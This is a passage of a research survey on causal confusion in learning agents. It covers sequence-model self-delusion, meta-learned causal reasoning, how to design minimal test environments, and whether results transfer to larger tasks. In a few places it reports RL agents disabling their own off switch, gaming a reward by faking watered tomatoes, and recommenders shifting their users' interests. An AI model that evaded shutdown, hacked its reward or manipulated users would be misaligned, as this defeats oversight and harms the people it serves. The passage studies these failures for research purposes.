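A partial model goes wrong because it leaves out what the agent saw. Imitation creates the same problem when the expert had information that the imitator lacks. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) studied this problem in sequence models, which predict the next item in a series from the items before it. Language models are the best-known kind. A sequence model can also act by predicting what an expert would do next and then doing it.

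In the smallest example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. The model trains on records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. The prize's location affects both the expert's choice and the outcome.

The model predicts the expert's results as well as possible. It gives each box a probability of 1/2, and once the expert has opened one, it predicts a prize with certainty. When the model itself picks a box, it has to pick at random, but its choice enters the record exactly as the expert's would. It therefore predicts a prize with certainty again, although the correct probability is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

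The error is easy to see in the formula for updating beliefs. Let θ be the location of the prize, a the action and o the outcome:

Action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Action as intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The factor P(a | θ) is the probability that an expert would have chosen a if the prize were at θ. The formula should include this factor when an expert chose a, and omit it when the model chose a without knowing θ.

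With two boxes, the delusion ends as soon as one is open. Ortega and colleagues also tried a bandit with five arms and repeated choices, where the model can keep deluding itself. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chooses the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. From these numbers one can work out how a single pull changes the odds that the pulled arm, and not some particular other arm, is the best:

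| How the model treats its own pull | After a win | After a loss |
|---|---|---|
| As evidence | 18 times higher | 2 times higher |
| As an intervention | 3 times higher | 3 times lower |

A model that treats its own choice of an arm as evidence that the arm is best becomes more confident in that arm even when it loses. The choice multiplies the odds by 6, because an expert would be six times as likely to choose the arm if it were the best, and a loss divides them by only 3, so the odds double after a losing round. In one of the published runs, the model chose the same wrong arm in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. Two of the three runs of this kind settled mainly on a wrong arm, while all three runs that treated actions as interventions ended up mostly on the right one. Three runs of each kind would be weak evidence on their own, but the arithmetic explains the results.

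The delusion disappears if the model has access to what the expert knew, and it matters less if the model's observations soon reveal that information. Otherwise, the model has to be trained differently. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model choose its own actions during training while an expert says what they would have done at each step. The training loss is larger when the model gave the expert's choice a lower probability. The model's own actions affect what happens next, but they are never used as examples of expert behaviour.

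This method requires an expert who is available during training. With only recorded demonstrations, it fails when the model chooses a different action from the expert, because the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording may start with the model's action, but the prize may have been somewhere else in that case. More recordings don't help, so solving the problem requires assumptions about what the expert might have known.

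*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) tested a less demanding remedy, retraining the model on the results of its own actions. In the test game, a player flips 15 switches, one at a time, to match a secret code and open a padlock. Ten of the code's digits were always the same and five changed from game to game. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, so a small transformer trained on their games learned to predict success even after flipping switches based on guesses.

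Douglas and colleagues then retrained the model on its own games, labelled by whether the lock had opened. The gap between its predictions of success and the true probabilities fell from 1.3863 to 0.1773 on their measure. Its success rate hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because retraining couldn't supply the five changing digits.

This is consistent with a warning by Ortega and colleagues that a model which retrains on its own text will only confirm its delusions. The labels in the padlock data recorded real failures, whereas text written by the model contains nothing to contradict the model.

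Douglas and colleagues also describe a related mistake, in which the hidden variable is the player's skill. In a three-round game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random, and then acts by predicting what a winner would do. Only a third of the winners started with a diamond, so the model starts with one only a third of the time. Yet it would always win after starting with a diamond, because it would copy the winners who did so, all of whom chose two more diamonds. The model starts with a diamond too rarely because its first choice reflects how often random players win from there, rather than how often it would win itself.

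Retraining the model on its own winning games gradually fixes this. The probability of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this process leads to an optimal policy, as long as the original players tried each action at least some of the time and the model observes the full state of the game.

### A model-free learner that acquired causal reasoning

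In the tests so far, researchers removed the error by changing what the learner recorded or how it trained. Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) asked in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* whether a learner could pick up the distinction between seeing and setting by itself. They used a model-free method closely related to A2C, meaning that nobody gives the learner a model of its environment or programs it to build one.

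Each episode presents a new causal diagram with five variables. Each arrow has a weight of 1 or −1, so a variable is the sum of its causes, some with the sign reversed, plus a little noise. One variable that has no causes is always hidden and may confound the others. The agent has four steps to gather information before a quiz. In the quiz, the environment sets one visible variable to −5 and tells the agent which. The agent then picks a visible variable and receives its value as the reward. On average, picking at random earns −1.25, and picking at random from the other three visible variables earns 0.

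Anyone who reasons from correlation will do badly on the quiz. Suppose A causes B with a weight of −1, nothing causes A, and the environment forces B to −5. The forced value gives no information about A, so A's average is still 0. If B had reached −5 without being forced, A would probably be high, at about 2.5 given equal noise in both. Someone who picks A expecting 2.5 has made the barometer mistake in reverse, by inferring the pressure from a needle that somebody else has pushed.

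The agent was a recurrent network whose inputs included its last action and last reward. Dasgupta and colleagues trained it on a large number of diagrams, then froze its weights and tested it on 408 new ones. With its weights frozen, the agent could learn about a new diagram only through its memory of the current episode. This approach is called meta-learning, in which training produces a procedure for learning.

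They ran three experiments, with eight trained copies of each agent:

- In the first, the agent could only observe. It could pick a variable and see what the others looked like in a case where that variable happened to be 5. It earned significantly more than the best possible player who knew every correlation but no causal directions.
- The second let the agent set variables itself. Overall it did only slightly better than the observing agent, and the difference could have been chance (p = 0.06). When a hidden common cause affected the quiz variable, its advantage was clear.
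- In the third, the quiz asked what would have happened on the previous step if the environment had set a different variable. The agent did better than one without access to that step's noise, but only where the noise decided which of several equally good variables came out highest.

The breakdown of the scores is stronger evidence of causal reasoning than the averages. In the first experiment, the agent outperformed the correlational player only when the quiz variable had causes. Without them, observing the variable and setting it give the same answer, so causal reasoning can't help. An agent that was just better at the task would probably have done better in both cases. Agents that chose which variables to examine also outperformed agents that examined them at random, so they had learned something about designing experiments.

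These results rule out one explanation of the dog's behaviour, that model-free reinforcement learning can only learn correlations. Unlike the dog, Dasgupta and colleagues' agent could remember its own actions, and it trained on thousands of different diagrams, so it couldn't do well by memorising what predicted reward in any one of them. However, the unseen diagrams came from the same generator as the training ones, so the experiments don't show that the agent would recognise a confounder in a task that looked different.

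The five tests differ in what they hide and in where the mistake occurs:

| Test | What is hidden | What the agent can set | Who is fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma against oneself | The agent's previous action | Whether it cooperates | Q-learning that pools old data, and population-based training |
| Casino | Drunkenness and blinking lights, which drive the impulse and the payout | Which machine it plays | Gamblers who follow their impulse, and algorithms that ignore it |
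| FuzzyBear | The kind of bear, which the agent sees but its model leaves out | Whether to visit, hug or run | A planner that relies on the model |
| Two boxes | The location of the prize, which the expert knew | Which box it opens | A sequence model that imitates the expert |
| Causal graphs | One variable and all the arrows | Any of the four visible variables, in the second and third experiments | A player who knows only correlations, but not the trained agent |

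## What makes a minimal causal environment a good test?

When a learning algorithm fails in a driving simulator, it may have made a causal mistake, but it may also have failed to recognise objects on the road, trained too briefly or had too small a network. Often nobody can tell which was responsible. By contrast, Ashton's dog sees only two binary variables and has four actions, so DQN had just 16 values to learn. It had a network of two 64-neuron layers and 100,000 episodes of training, so weak perception, a small network and a lack of data are all poor explanations for what it did.

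Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call this kind of experiment scientific testing. They contrast it with benchmarking, which identifies the highest-scoring algorithm but doesn't explain why it scored highest. Of 144 empirical reinforcement learning papers from one large 2022 conference, 131 contained benchmarks and only 51 contained scientific tests.

Small tasks can still be hard to learn, though. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) trained two standard algorithms on grids no larger than ten by ten, and had to tune them a lot before they maximised even the visible reward. A designer therefore has to show that the algorithm can learn the task when the causal difficulty is absent.

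### Building the task

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) lists five criteria for small experiments: they should target one key issue, strip away distracting factors, push agents beyond the normal range, come in a range of sizes, and run in under 30 minutes on an ordinary processor. A causal test needs a few more criteria. The paper's own experiments cover exploration, memory, noise and similar issues, but not causal mistakes. The closest is an "umbrella problem" in which only the first decision matters and a long chain of "confounding variables" follows. It tests whether the agent can credit a late reward to an early choice.

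The designer should be able to work out the best policy and its value by hand. Otherwise, the designer can't tell whether a score of 2.06 in the dog's world is a failure or the highest possible score. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) also advises starting with an environment where the experimenter is highly confident of the outcome. It cites Baird's counterexample, a seven-state problem from 1995 that makes a common learning rule diverge when it trains on another policy's data. Because researchers expected the divergence, they learned something when certain additions to the rule seemed to prevent it.

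A control condition should remove the causal difficulty and nothing else. Ashton's visible-pressure control shows that DQN can learn the task, but a dog that sees the pressure no longer needs the barometer. When pressure doesn't depend on its past values, showing the dog its last action would be a cleaner control, because the barometer would still be the only source of information about the weather and the best score would still be 4.12.

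The shortcut has to be tempting. If the penalties for waiting and pressing were each 4 instead of 1, even a learner that confuses the two kinds of high reading would put on its coat and leave, because the penalty for pressing the button would be too large, and it would pass the test despite its confusion. The agent also has to find the shortcut. In deep sea, an exploration task described by Osband and colleagues, the agent earns the main reward only if it moves right at all N steps, which an agent moving at random does on average once in 2ᴺ episodes. If a barometer button lay at the end of such a path, an algorithm could seem immune to the shortcut simply because it had never pressed the button.

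The agent must also be able to reach the right answer with the information it has. The dog can, since the rule "leave if the reading is high, otherwise wait" needs only the current reading. In a memory test by Osband and colleagues, however, the agent sees a signal at the first step and must repeat it at the last. DQN has no memory, so it learned nothing when the episode was longer than one step. A memory test is meant to detect this failure, but in a causal test it could be mistaken for causal confusion.

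Finally, the designer should be able to adjust the difficulty, because testing a range of settings can show why an agent fails as well as whether it does. In the same memory test, an actor-critic agent with a recurrent network did well up to a length of 30 steps and no better than chance beyond that. Its training procedure passed errors back through 30 steps, so the length at which performance dropped revealed the cause.

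### Judging the results

A score alone can hide a causal mistake. Osband and colleagues put many of their scores on a scale from 0, for an agent that acts at random, to 1, for the best policy. A dog that acts at random averages −2 when pressure has no memory, so on this scale a dog that presses the button when the reading is low gets 0.66. With that score, the dog looks like a mediocre learner rather than one that has misunderstood the barometer. Their memory test has an even more lenient standard, under which a run passes if the agent's shortfall from the best policy is less than 75% of a random agent's. The button-pressing dog's shortfall is 34% of a random dog's, so it would pass comfortably.

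The experimenter therefore has to record what the trained agent does in each situation. Ashton did this by counting the policies as well as averaging the rewards. Such records mattered in one of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds, where A2C learned to disable its own off switch, but this changed its score by only 4 points in a task where reaching the goal is worth 50.

The number of training runs matters too, because runs that differ only in their random seed can produce different policies. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) describes how researchers ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' averages could look like the results of different algorithms. When Patterson and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment with 30 runs instead of the original five, the average score was lower and the runs varied more.

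Jordan and colleagues found that ranking algorithms by their average scores across many tasks can take hundreds or thousands of runs per task. Testing whether an agent presses a button takes fewer, but ten is still not many. None of Ashton's ten A2C dogs pressed the button when pressure was hidden and had no memory. If A2C learned to press it in a quarter of all runs, there would still be about a 6% chance that none of ten runs would show this. It takes 59 runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence.

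A good test should also include every run in its results. Leike and colleagues trained 20 agents on each task and dropped the worst quarter, because A2C tended to be unstable. That is reasonable for studying what an algorithm does once it has learned the task, but in a causal test it could remove the evidence of causal mistakes, because those mistakes lower the agent's score. If an algorithm learned the shortcut in five of 20 runs, all five might be dropped.

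The last rule is to leave the algorithm untuned, as Ashton did. Someone who adjusts the settings until the dog stops pressing the button has shown only that some settings work, and has relied on knowing the correct behaviour to find them. Patterson and colleagues warn of the related problem of researchers adjusting an environment until it suits their algorithm. But default settings can be bad for reasons unrelated to causation, as the Huber loss may have been for DQN. In one comparison, Osband and colleagues made a sensible compromise by choosing each agent's learning rate on the basic tasks and keeping it fixed for the rest. For the dog, this would mean doing any tuning in the control condition and fixing the settings before hiding anything.

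### A hidden performance measure tests for something else

Osband and colleagues judge agents by the reward the agents trained on. Leike and colleagues add a second measure, the performance function, which describes what the designer really wants and is never shown to the agent. They call a task a robustness problem when the two measures are the same and a specification problem when they differ.

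Their tomato-watering task is a specification problem. The agent waters tomatoes by walking over them, and each tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at each step. The agent's reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered, while the performance function counts the tomatoes that are actually watered. One cell of the grid puts a bucket over the agent's head, which makes every tomato look watered. Both A2C and Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, learned to use the bucket, so they earned high rewards but scored badly on the performance function.

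The agent tampers with a reading, as the dog does, but the bucket earns it the maximum reward, so this is reward hacking and not a causal error. The agent could not learn from its own experience that the designer cares about the real tomatoes. Leike and colleagues accept that this can seem unfair to the agent, but reply that real designers are also likely to write down the wrong reward. The task is a good test of reward gaming, but an agent with a perfect causal model of the garden would still fail it.

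A causal test should therefore use a correct reward, which makes it a robustness problem in Leike and colleagues' terms. In their closest equivalent to the dog's problem, drinking whisky earns the agent 5 points but makes its later actions mostly random, so it takes much longer to reach a goal worth 50. Rainbow, which learns off-policy, drank the whisky and lost reward. When they gave it an on-policy update instead, it learned to avoid the whisky.

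The pattern matches the barometer results, but for a different reason. Off-policy learning values the drunk state as if the agent could act perfectly from then on, which it can't. The agent doesn't confuse two situations, because it can see whether it has drunk the whisky. Leike and colleagues restricted Rainbow to one-step updates because with three-step returns it would quickly learn to avoid the whisky. Three-step returns might also stop DQN from pressing the barometer's button, but they wouldn't show that the agent understood causes in either case.

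### Why the experimenter has to intervene as well

Even a complete record of an agent's behaviour may not show what the agent relies on. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* with a T-shaped maze that has a reward at one end of the crossbar. In the basic version, the floor (grass or sand) always matches the side the reward is on. They trained agent A only on mazes where the two match, and agent B on every combination of floor and side.

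In the basic version, the agents behaved almost identically. The experimenters then set the reward's position independently of the floor, and the floor independently of the reward:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left when the reward is on the left, basic version | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Goes left when the experimenter puts the reward on the left | 53.6% | 99.6% |
| Goes to the side that matches a floor set by the experimenter | 99.6% | 51.5% |

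Agent A had learned to follow the floor, and no amount of watching it in the basic maze would have revealed this.

Another of their experiments shows that an agent can pass a memory test without any internal memory. A signal at the start of a wide corridor indicated which way to turn at the end. The agent walked along the left or right wall depending on the signal, then used the wall to decide where to turn, and it turned correctly about 98% of the time. When the experimenters pushed it to the opposite wall, its success rate fell to 10.7% for one signal and 0.4% for the other. The memory test by Osband and colleagues doesn't have this loophole, because nothing the agent does changes what it sees later.

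The dog's world needs the same treatment, because Ashton let the dog intervene on the barometer but never intervened on what the dog saw.

### Eleven newer environments

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha et al., December 2025) includes eleven environments for evaluating causal reinforcement learning, most of which break at least one of these rules.

Three of the environments are versions of CartPole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The agent normally sees four numbers describing the cart and pole. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues added eight more that encode the best action during training and become noise during testing. Standard PPO's score in the version with the ordinary pole fell from 416 to 15. Their own method, CausalPPO, scored 500 both times.

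However, CausalPPO receives only the four original numbers. The test changes only the other eight, so CausalPPO's score could change only by chance. The experiment shows that standard PPO will rely on a shortcut that later disappears, and that removing the shortcut helps if somebody already knows which inputs to remove, but it doesn't show that any algorithm can find those inputs. A fairer comparison would give every method all twelve numbers. The training data came from four domains in which the shortcut took different forms, so a method could in principle detect which inputs had an unstable relationship with the best action. The agent also can't set any of the eight numbers, so the task has no equivalent of the barometer's button.

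Four more environments have a hidden variable U, which takes one of two values at the start of each episode and determines the best behaviour. In one, the agent chooses between slot machines for 12 steps and at each step gets a hint about U that is wrong 35% of the time. All four are hidden-task problems, in which the agent has to work out which of two tasks it is facing. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues call them confounded, but they define a confounder as something that influences both the action and the reward, and here the agent chooses its own actions and learns about U only through what it observes.

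Their method for these tasks adds a recurrent network that estimates U from the episode so far. Its average success rate was 98.7%, compared with 74.7% for standard PPO. But the network was trained using the true value of U, while standard PPO had neither that information nor a memory. Testing a recurrent version of PPO that receives its past actions and rewards would show how much of the gain came from memory alone.

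Memory may well explain most of the result. The recurrent network identified U with 100% accuracy, which the hints alone can't explain. If the 12 hints are independent, a majority vote among them is right about 85% of the time, and only about 63% in the harder version, where 45% of hints are wrong. The network also saw the rewards, which probably revealed U once the agent had tried a machine.

These tasks also show why a calculated best score is useful. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues' upper limit was an "oracle", a PPO agent that could see U, but their method beat it on three of the four tasks. No method can really do better than the best policy that knows U, so the trained oracle fell slightly short of that policy.

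The three offline environments do contain strict confounding. In one, past doctors chose doses using a biased impression of a patient's hidden sensitivity, and that sensitivity also determined the best dose. The records include a noisy but unbiased measure of the sensitivity. The method that used this measure earned about 65% more reward than a baseline without it. But the published algorithm trains its policy only to imitate the recorded doses, so giving the baseline the same measure would make the two methods identical. The result therefore shows that the measure is useful, but not whether the method corrected for the doctors' bias. The eleventh environment adds visual distractions to camera images and doesn't test for a causal mistake.

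Each of these results also rests on only three to five random seeds.

### A redesigned barometer test

A better version of the dog's problem, based on these rules, would vary three things: the barometer's accuracy a, the penalty c for waiting or pressing, and whether the dog can see its own last action. The other numbers are the ones Ashton used in the version where pressure doesn't depend on its earlier values. The values and predictions below are calculations, and nobody appears to have run this test.

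Leaving without a coat on an untouched high reading is worth H = 12.8a − 6.4, and leaving with a coat on a low reading is worth L = 9.6a − 6.8. The three main policies then earn, without discounting:

- wait for a high reading: H − c
- leave at once, dressed by the reading: (H + L) / 2
- press when the reading is low: (H − c) / 2

Pressing is always worth half as much as waiting, so whenever waiting is worthwhile, pressing is a clear mistake.

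A one-step learner that can't see its last action gives genuine and forced high readings the same value. With a discount factor of 0.95, it prefers pressing to the coat as long as the share of high readings that are forced stays below

1 − (L + c) / (0.95 × H)

That share is 40% for a dog that acts at random and 50% for one that always presses on a low reading. If the limit is well above 50%, pressing should persist. If it is between 40% and 50%, the dog should switch back and forth. If it is below zero, pressing never looks better.

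One more change deals with the Huber loss. Dividing every reward and cost by 16 puts the outcome of each walk between −0.5 and 0.5, so the error in its estimated value never needs to exceed 1. In that range the Huber loss is the same as squared error. The best policy stays the same, and nobody has to alter the algorithm. The table gives values in the original units:

| Accuracy | Cost | Best policy and its value | Limit on forced readings | DQN, last action hidden | DQN, last action shown |
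|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.25 | Wait, 4.87 | 57% | Presses | Waits |
| 0.9 | 1 | Wait, 4.12 | 42% | Some runs press, others take the coat | Waits |
| 0.9 | 4 | Dress and leave, 3.48 | Below zero | Dresses and leaves | Dresses and leaves |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | Wait, 2.31 | 93% | Presses | Waits |
| 0.7 | 1 | Wait, 1.56 | 62% | Presses | Waits |
| 0.7 | 4 | Dress and leave, 1.24 | Below zero | Dresses and leaves | Dresses and leaves |
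| 0.5 | 1 | Leave without a coat, 0 | None | Leaves without a coat | Leaves without a coat |

The least obvious prediction is that a less accurate barometer makes the button more tempting. At an accuracy of 0.7, a low reading is such weak evidence of rain that taking the coat has a slightly negative expected value, which makes it a poor alternative to pressing. In the last row the barometer is useless, so a dog that still pressed its button would have some problem other than mistaking a predictor for a cause.

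The right-hand column is the control, so the experimenter should run it first. If DQN can't find the best policy there, its behaviour in the hidden condition means little. A2C should avoid the button in every row, but it may not always find the best policy. For example, at an accuracy of 0.7 and a cost of 1, waiting earns only 0.32 more than leaving at once, and A2C has previously learned the second-best policy instead of the best one.

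The fourth row shows why the experimenter must record behaviour. Pressing earns 1.16 and dressing by the reading earns 1.24, but over 10,000 evaluation episodes, chance alone would typically shift the difference between two such averages by about 0.1. The experimenter therefore couldn't reliably distinguish a deceived dog from a cautious one by their scores.

Running each of the 14 conditions 60 times takes 840 runs per algorithm, which is feasible for a task this small. A full evaluation of DQN on the much larger set of experiments by Osband and colleagues cost less than $6 in 2019.

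Two extra conditions would test whether the loss function was responsible for DQN's original failure. Both would set the accuracy to 0.7 and the cost to 3, and hide the last action. DQN would train with the original rewards in one condition and with rewards divided by 16 in the other. The best policy in both is to dress according to the reading and leave. With the smaller rewards, pressing the button is worth at most −0.57 in the original units, compared with −0.08 for taking the coat, so the dog should take the coat. With the original rewards, the Huber calculation gives values of about 3.9 for pressing and 3.5 for the coat, so the dog should press the button.

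## Do results from toy environments carry over to larger ones?

The redesigned barometer test would show which algorithms press a button in a world of three variables, but not whether the same algorithms go wrong in larger worlds. Only one study appears to have tested the same algorithm in both a toy environment and a larger one. The same failure occurred in both, but the remedy worked only in the toy environment.

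### From the unit tests to a news service

Krueger and colleagues found that population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst learners in a group with copies of the best, often failed their unit tests. They then tried it in a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and a small neural network predicts which type of article the user will click and puts an article of that type at the top of the page. The user's type then becomes more loyal to the service, in proportion to its interest in that article, and slightly more interested in similar articles.

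Loyalty compounds quickly because the chance of a visit depends exponentially on it. A user type with the maximum interest of 1 in the top article gains 0.03 in loyalty per visit. After 100 such visits, that type is about 20 times as likely to visit as before, relative to a type whose loyalty hasn't changed. A single type had typically come to dominate the service after a few hundred steps.

As in the unit tests, learners aren't supposed to gain by changing their inputs, which here means the audience. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without population-based training, using matching random seeds. Population-based training copied the most accurate learners every ten steps. Accuracy rose faster with it, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall.

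A more accurate recommender might change its audience more just because it shows people what they like, so Krueger and colleagues also compared learners at equal accuracy. Population-based training was associated with smaller shifts in users when accuracy was below 60%, and with larger shifts when it was above 60%. They suggest that only fairly strong learners can exploit the opportunity to change their users.

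The comparison can't establish this, because accuracy partly results from the shift. Users are easier to predict when only one type is left on the service. Learners with population-based training also reach any given accuracy sooner, so their users have had less time to change. This could explain the smaller shifts at low accuracy.

Krueger and colleagues conclude that the experiment validates their unit tests, but it supports them for only one algorithm. The experiment did not include Q-learning, which had also failed a unit test. The interval was always ten steps, so we can't tell whether population-based training was selecting for long-term gains or picking up a correlation. The unit tests had distinguished between these two explanations. Krueger and colleagues also call the simulation "an extremely crude representation of reality", and its audience shifts by design whichever algorithm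 is used.

Context swapping, which worked in the unit tests, failed here. It needs interchangeable copies of the environment, but the 20 copies of the news service start with identical users and then diverge as their learners recommend different articles, so the best recommendation in one copy may be bad in another. Swapping mainly slowed learning when there was no population-based training, and it made no significant difference to the shift in users when there was.

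A diagnosis carries over if the larger environment contains the mechanism behind the failure. A fix may also depend on other features of the small environment, such as interchangeable copies. In the dog's world, A2C could learn to avoid the button because the press and the walk were close enough together for its five-step returns to connect them. Suppose instead that the needle stayed where it was pushed, and that the dog had to take ten steps from the barometer to the front door. No five-step batch would contain both the press and the walk, so A2C would have to rely on its critic's estimates, much as DQN relies on its own. DQN's mistake might well persist in a larger house, but there is less reason to expect A2C to keep succeeding there.

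### One extra input for an imitation learner

Other researchers started with larger tasks and added a misleading cue. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, studied behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict an expert's action from what the expert saw. Their motivating example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to predict braking from the light. But when it drives the car, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so the network never starts braking.

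They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without the expert's previous action as an extra input. In two control tasks, a simulated car on a hill and a one-legged robot, the previous action was an extra number. In three Atari games it was a digit in the corner of the screen. All the networks predicted the expert's actions on unseen demonstrations almost perfectly, but they played very differently:

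| Average reward | Previous action hidden | Previous action shown | Shown, after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 15.0 | −4.0 | 11.6 |
| Enduro | 39.5 | 30.5 | 32.4 |
| UpNDown | 80.9 | 24.8 | 66.3 |

In Pong, the network that was given a digit showing the player's last action predicted the expert better than the network without it, but played worse. Experts often repeat their last action, so the digit is a good predictor while an expert is playing. When the network plays, the digit shows the network's own last action, and it can get stuck repeating a mistake.

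Letting the dog see its own last action should fix the problem, because the dog learns from its own rewards. An imitation learner has no rewards to learn from, and its training favours any input that predicts the expert's actions, so showing it its last action would risk causing the failure.

The remedy first trains one network with random subsets of its inputs blanked out and a list of which ones are missing, so that it learns a policy for every subset. The network then plays the game with various subsets, and a linear regression estimates how much each input adds to the reward. The regression is necessary because the Atari version has 30 inputs and so about a billion subsets. The remedy needed only tens of episodes in the two control tasks. However, de Haan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested it only in synthetic settings, which were simpler than the driving tasks they had in mind.

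Dropout, a method from driving research that hides information about past actions during training, transferred unevenly. Compared with training without it, dropout raised the reward in UpNDown to 40.4 but lowered it in Pong to −8.3.

Researchers keep finding new versions of the problem and fixing them one at a time. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) presents a simulator and a causal benchmark for driving systems that copy their own past motion. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where the expert looked to steer a network away from irrelevant parts of an image, but it isn't designed for networks that copy past actions.

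Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, found the problem in a system that corrects a robot while it works. A large base model proposes an action, and a small network adds a correction that it learns from a human operator's interventions. If the base model proposes moving 5 mm and the operator moves 7 mm, the correct output is +2 mm. If the small network is shown the proposed 5, it can cancel the proposal by outputting "7 − 5". It then has to learn the operator's whole action from the camera images, without the benefit of the base model's skill.

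Guo and colleagues prove that training the correction this way is equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch, however much data there is. A clone could still do well with enough data, but here a small network has only a few interventions to learn from. Guo and colleagues therefore hide the base model's proposal from the network. With two hours of human data, the complete method raised a robot's success rate at inserting a plug into a socket from 10.0% to 53.3%. The 10.0% is the rate with no correction at all, so the comparison doesn't measure how much hiding the proposal contributed.

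### Moving the coin

In CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, the agent avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a PPO agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested it with the coin elsewhere. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

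The test has the same structure as the small maze where the floor always matched the side of the reward. The agent earned full reward during training by running right, so unlike the dog, it had no experience that would correct it.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. In a related game, a mouse trained in mazes with cheese in the top right corner kept heading for the corner even when the cheese could appear anywhere in a small region around it, and it improved only when the region was quite large. The two games aren't directly comparable, since a stray coin could be far from the end of the level while the cheese was always near the corner. Still, the results suggest that it's hard to predict from one environment how many counterexamples an agent will need in another.

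CoinRun also showed that PPO's actor and critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, which could be easy to miss in a very small test. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the agent ran through it on all 114 occasions, even though its critic gave the highest value to standing just before the wall. The dog has only four possible observations, so there are few ways for its actor and critic to differ like this.

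One advantage of the small environment was that researchers could calculate how likely an agent was to be pursuing a goal, which quickly becomes intractable in large environments. Langosco and colleagues formally define the failure they study by whether an agent's path looks more like the pursuit of some goal or like an arbitrary routine. In a gridworld, they calculated a 0.9999 probability that paths towards the wrong place were goal-directed, compared with 0.0674 for paths that got stuck.

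More recent evidence comes from robot models trained on data that nobody deliberately confounded. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes. In a simulated kitchen scene, three of these models were told to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently tried to pick up a can of Coke instead, a task from a different part of the training data.

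Xing and colleagues explain this by how laboratories build such collections. Each laboratory films its own tasks from its own camera positions, so the viewpoint reveals which laboratory the data came from, and therefore which task is likely. For two sub-datasets with no viewpoints or object positions in common, they derive the strength of this link on a scale from 0 to 1:

link = 4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of viewpoints and positions within each sub-dataset, measured in bits. With one viewpoint and one position in each, C is 0 and the link is perfect. With two equally common ones, C is 4 and the link is 0.5. With four it is still 0.33. The number of episodes doesn't appear in the formula, so filming more of the same leaves the shortcut intact. It helps to vary the scenes within each sub-dataset and to use some of the same ones in several.

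### Atari games with part of the screen hidden

Li and colleagues tested strict confounding in twelve Atari games. A learner trains on records of play by a skilled demonstrator that sees the whole screen, but part of the screen is masked in the records. In Pong, the mask hides the opponent. The demonstrator hits the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, but the learner can't see this, so it overrates central shots.

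Their algorithm, Causal DQN, corrects for this by assuming the worst about whatever the records don't show. If the demonstrator chose action x in a fraction P of the cases that look like the present one, then for a single decision:

lowest possible value of x = P × (average observed reward) + (1 − P) × (worst possible reward)

In the hockey example, half of the players close to the goal shoot, and half of their shots go in, so the lowest possible scoring rate if everyone shoots is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25. The true rate is also 0.25 here, but the bound is usually lower than the true rate. For longer games, Causal DQN adds the value of the next situation to the first term and the value of the worst possible next situation to the second.

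Li and colleagues trained each method for a million steps with five random seeds. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, the averages were:

| Method | Learns from | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Causal DQN | The demonstrator's records | 1.04 |
| DQN | The demonstrator's records | 0.10 |
| DQN with memory | The demonstrator's records | 0.09 |
| DQN | Its own play on the masked screen | 0.13 |

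The gap between the first two rows is large, and Causal DQN did better in every game, but confounding may not explain the whole gap. Ordinary DQN can overrate actions that are rare in its records even when nothing is hidden, and Causal DQN's pessimism about rare actions protects it from that error too. Training both methods on records of the full screen would separate the two effects, but this comparison doesn't include that control. A learner that just copies the demonstrator's most common action would also be a useful baseline, since the formula favours common actions.

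The learner in the last row is closest to the dog's situation because it chooses its own actions. Li and colleagues report that its scores usually began to rise after about three million steps. At least in these games, a learner that could experiment was slow to improve on the masked screen but eventually did.

### What larger test suites give up

Some researchers have built environments between these extremes, with more realism than the dog's world but more control than a commercial game.

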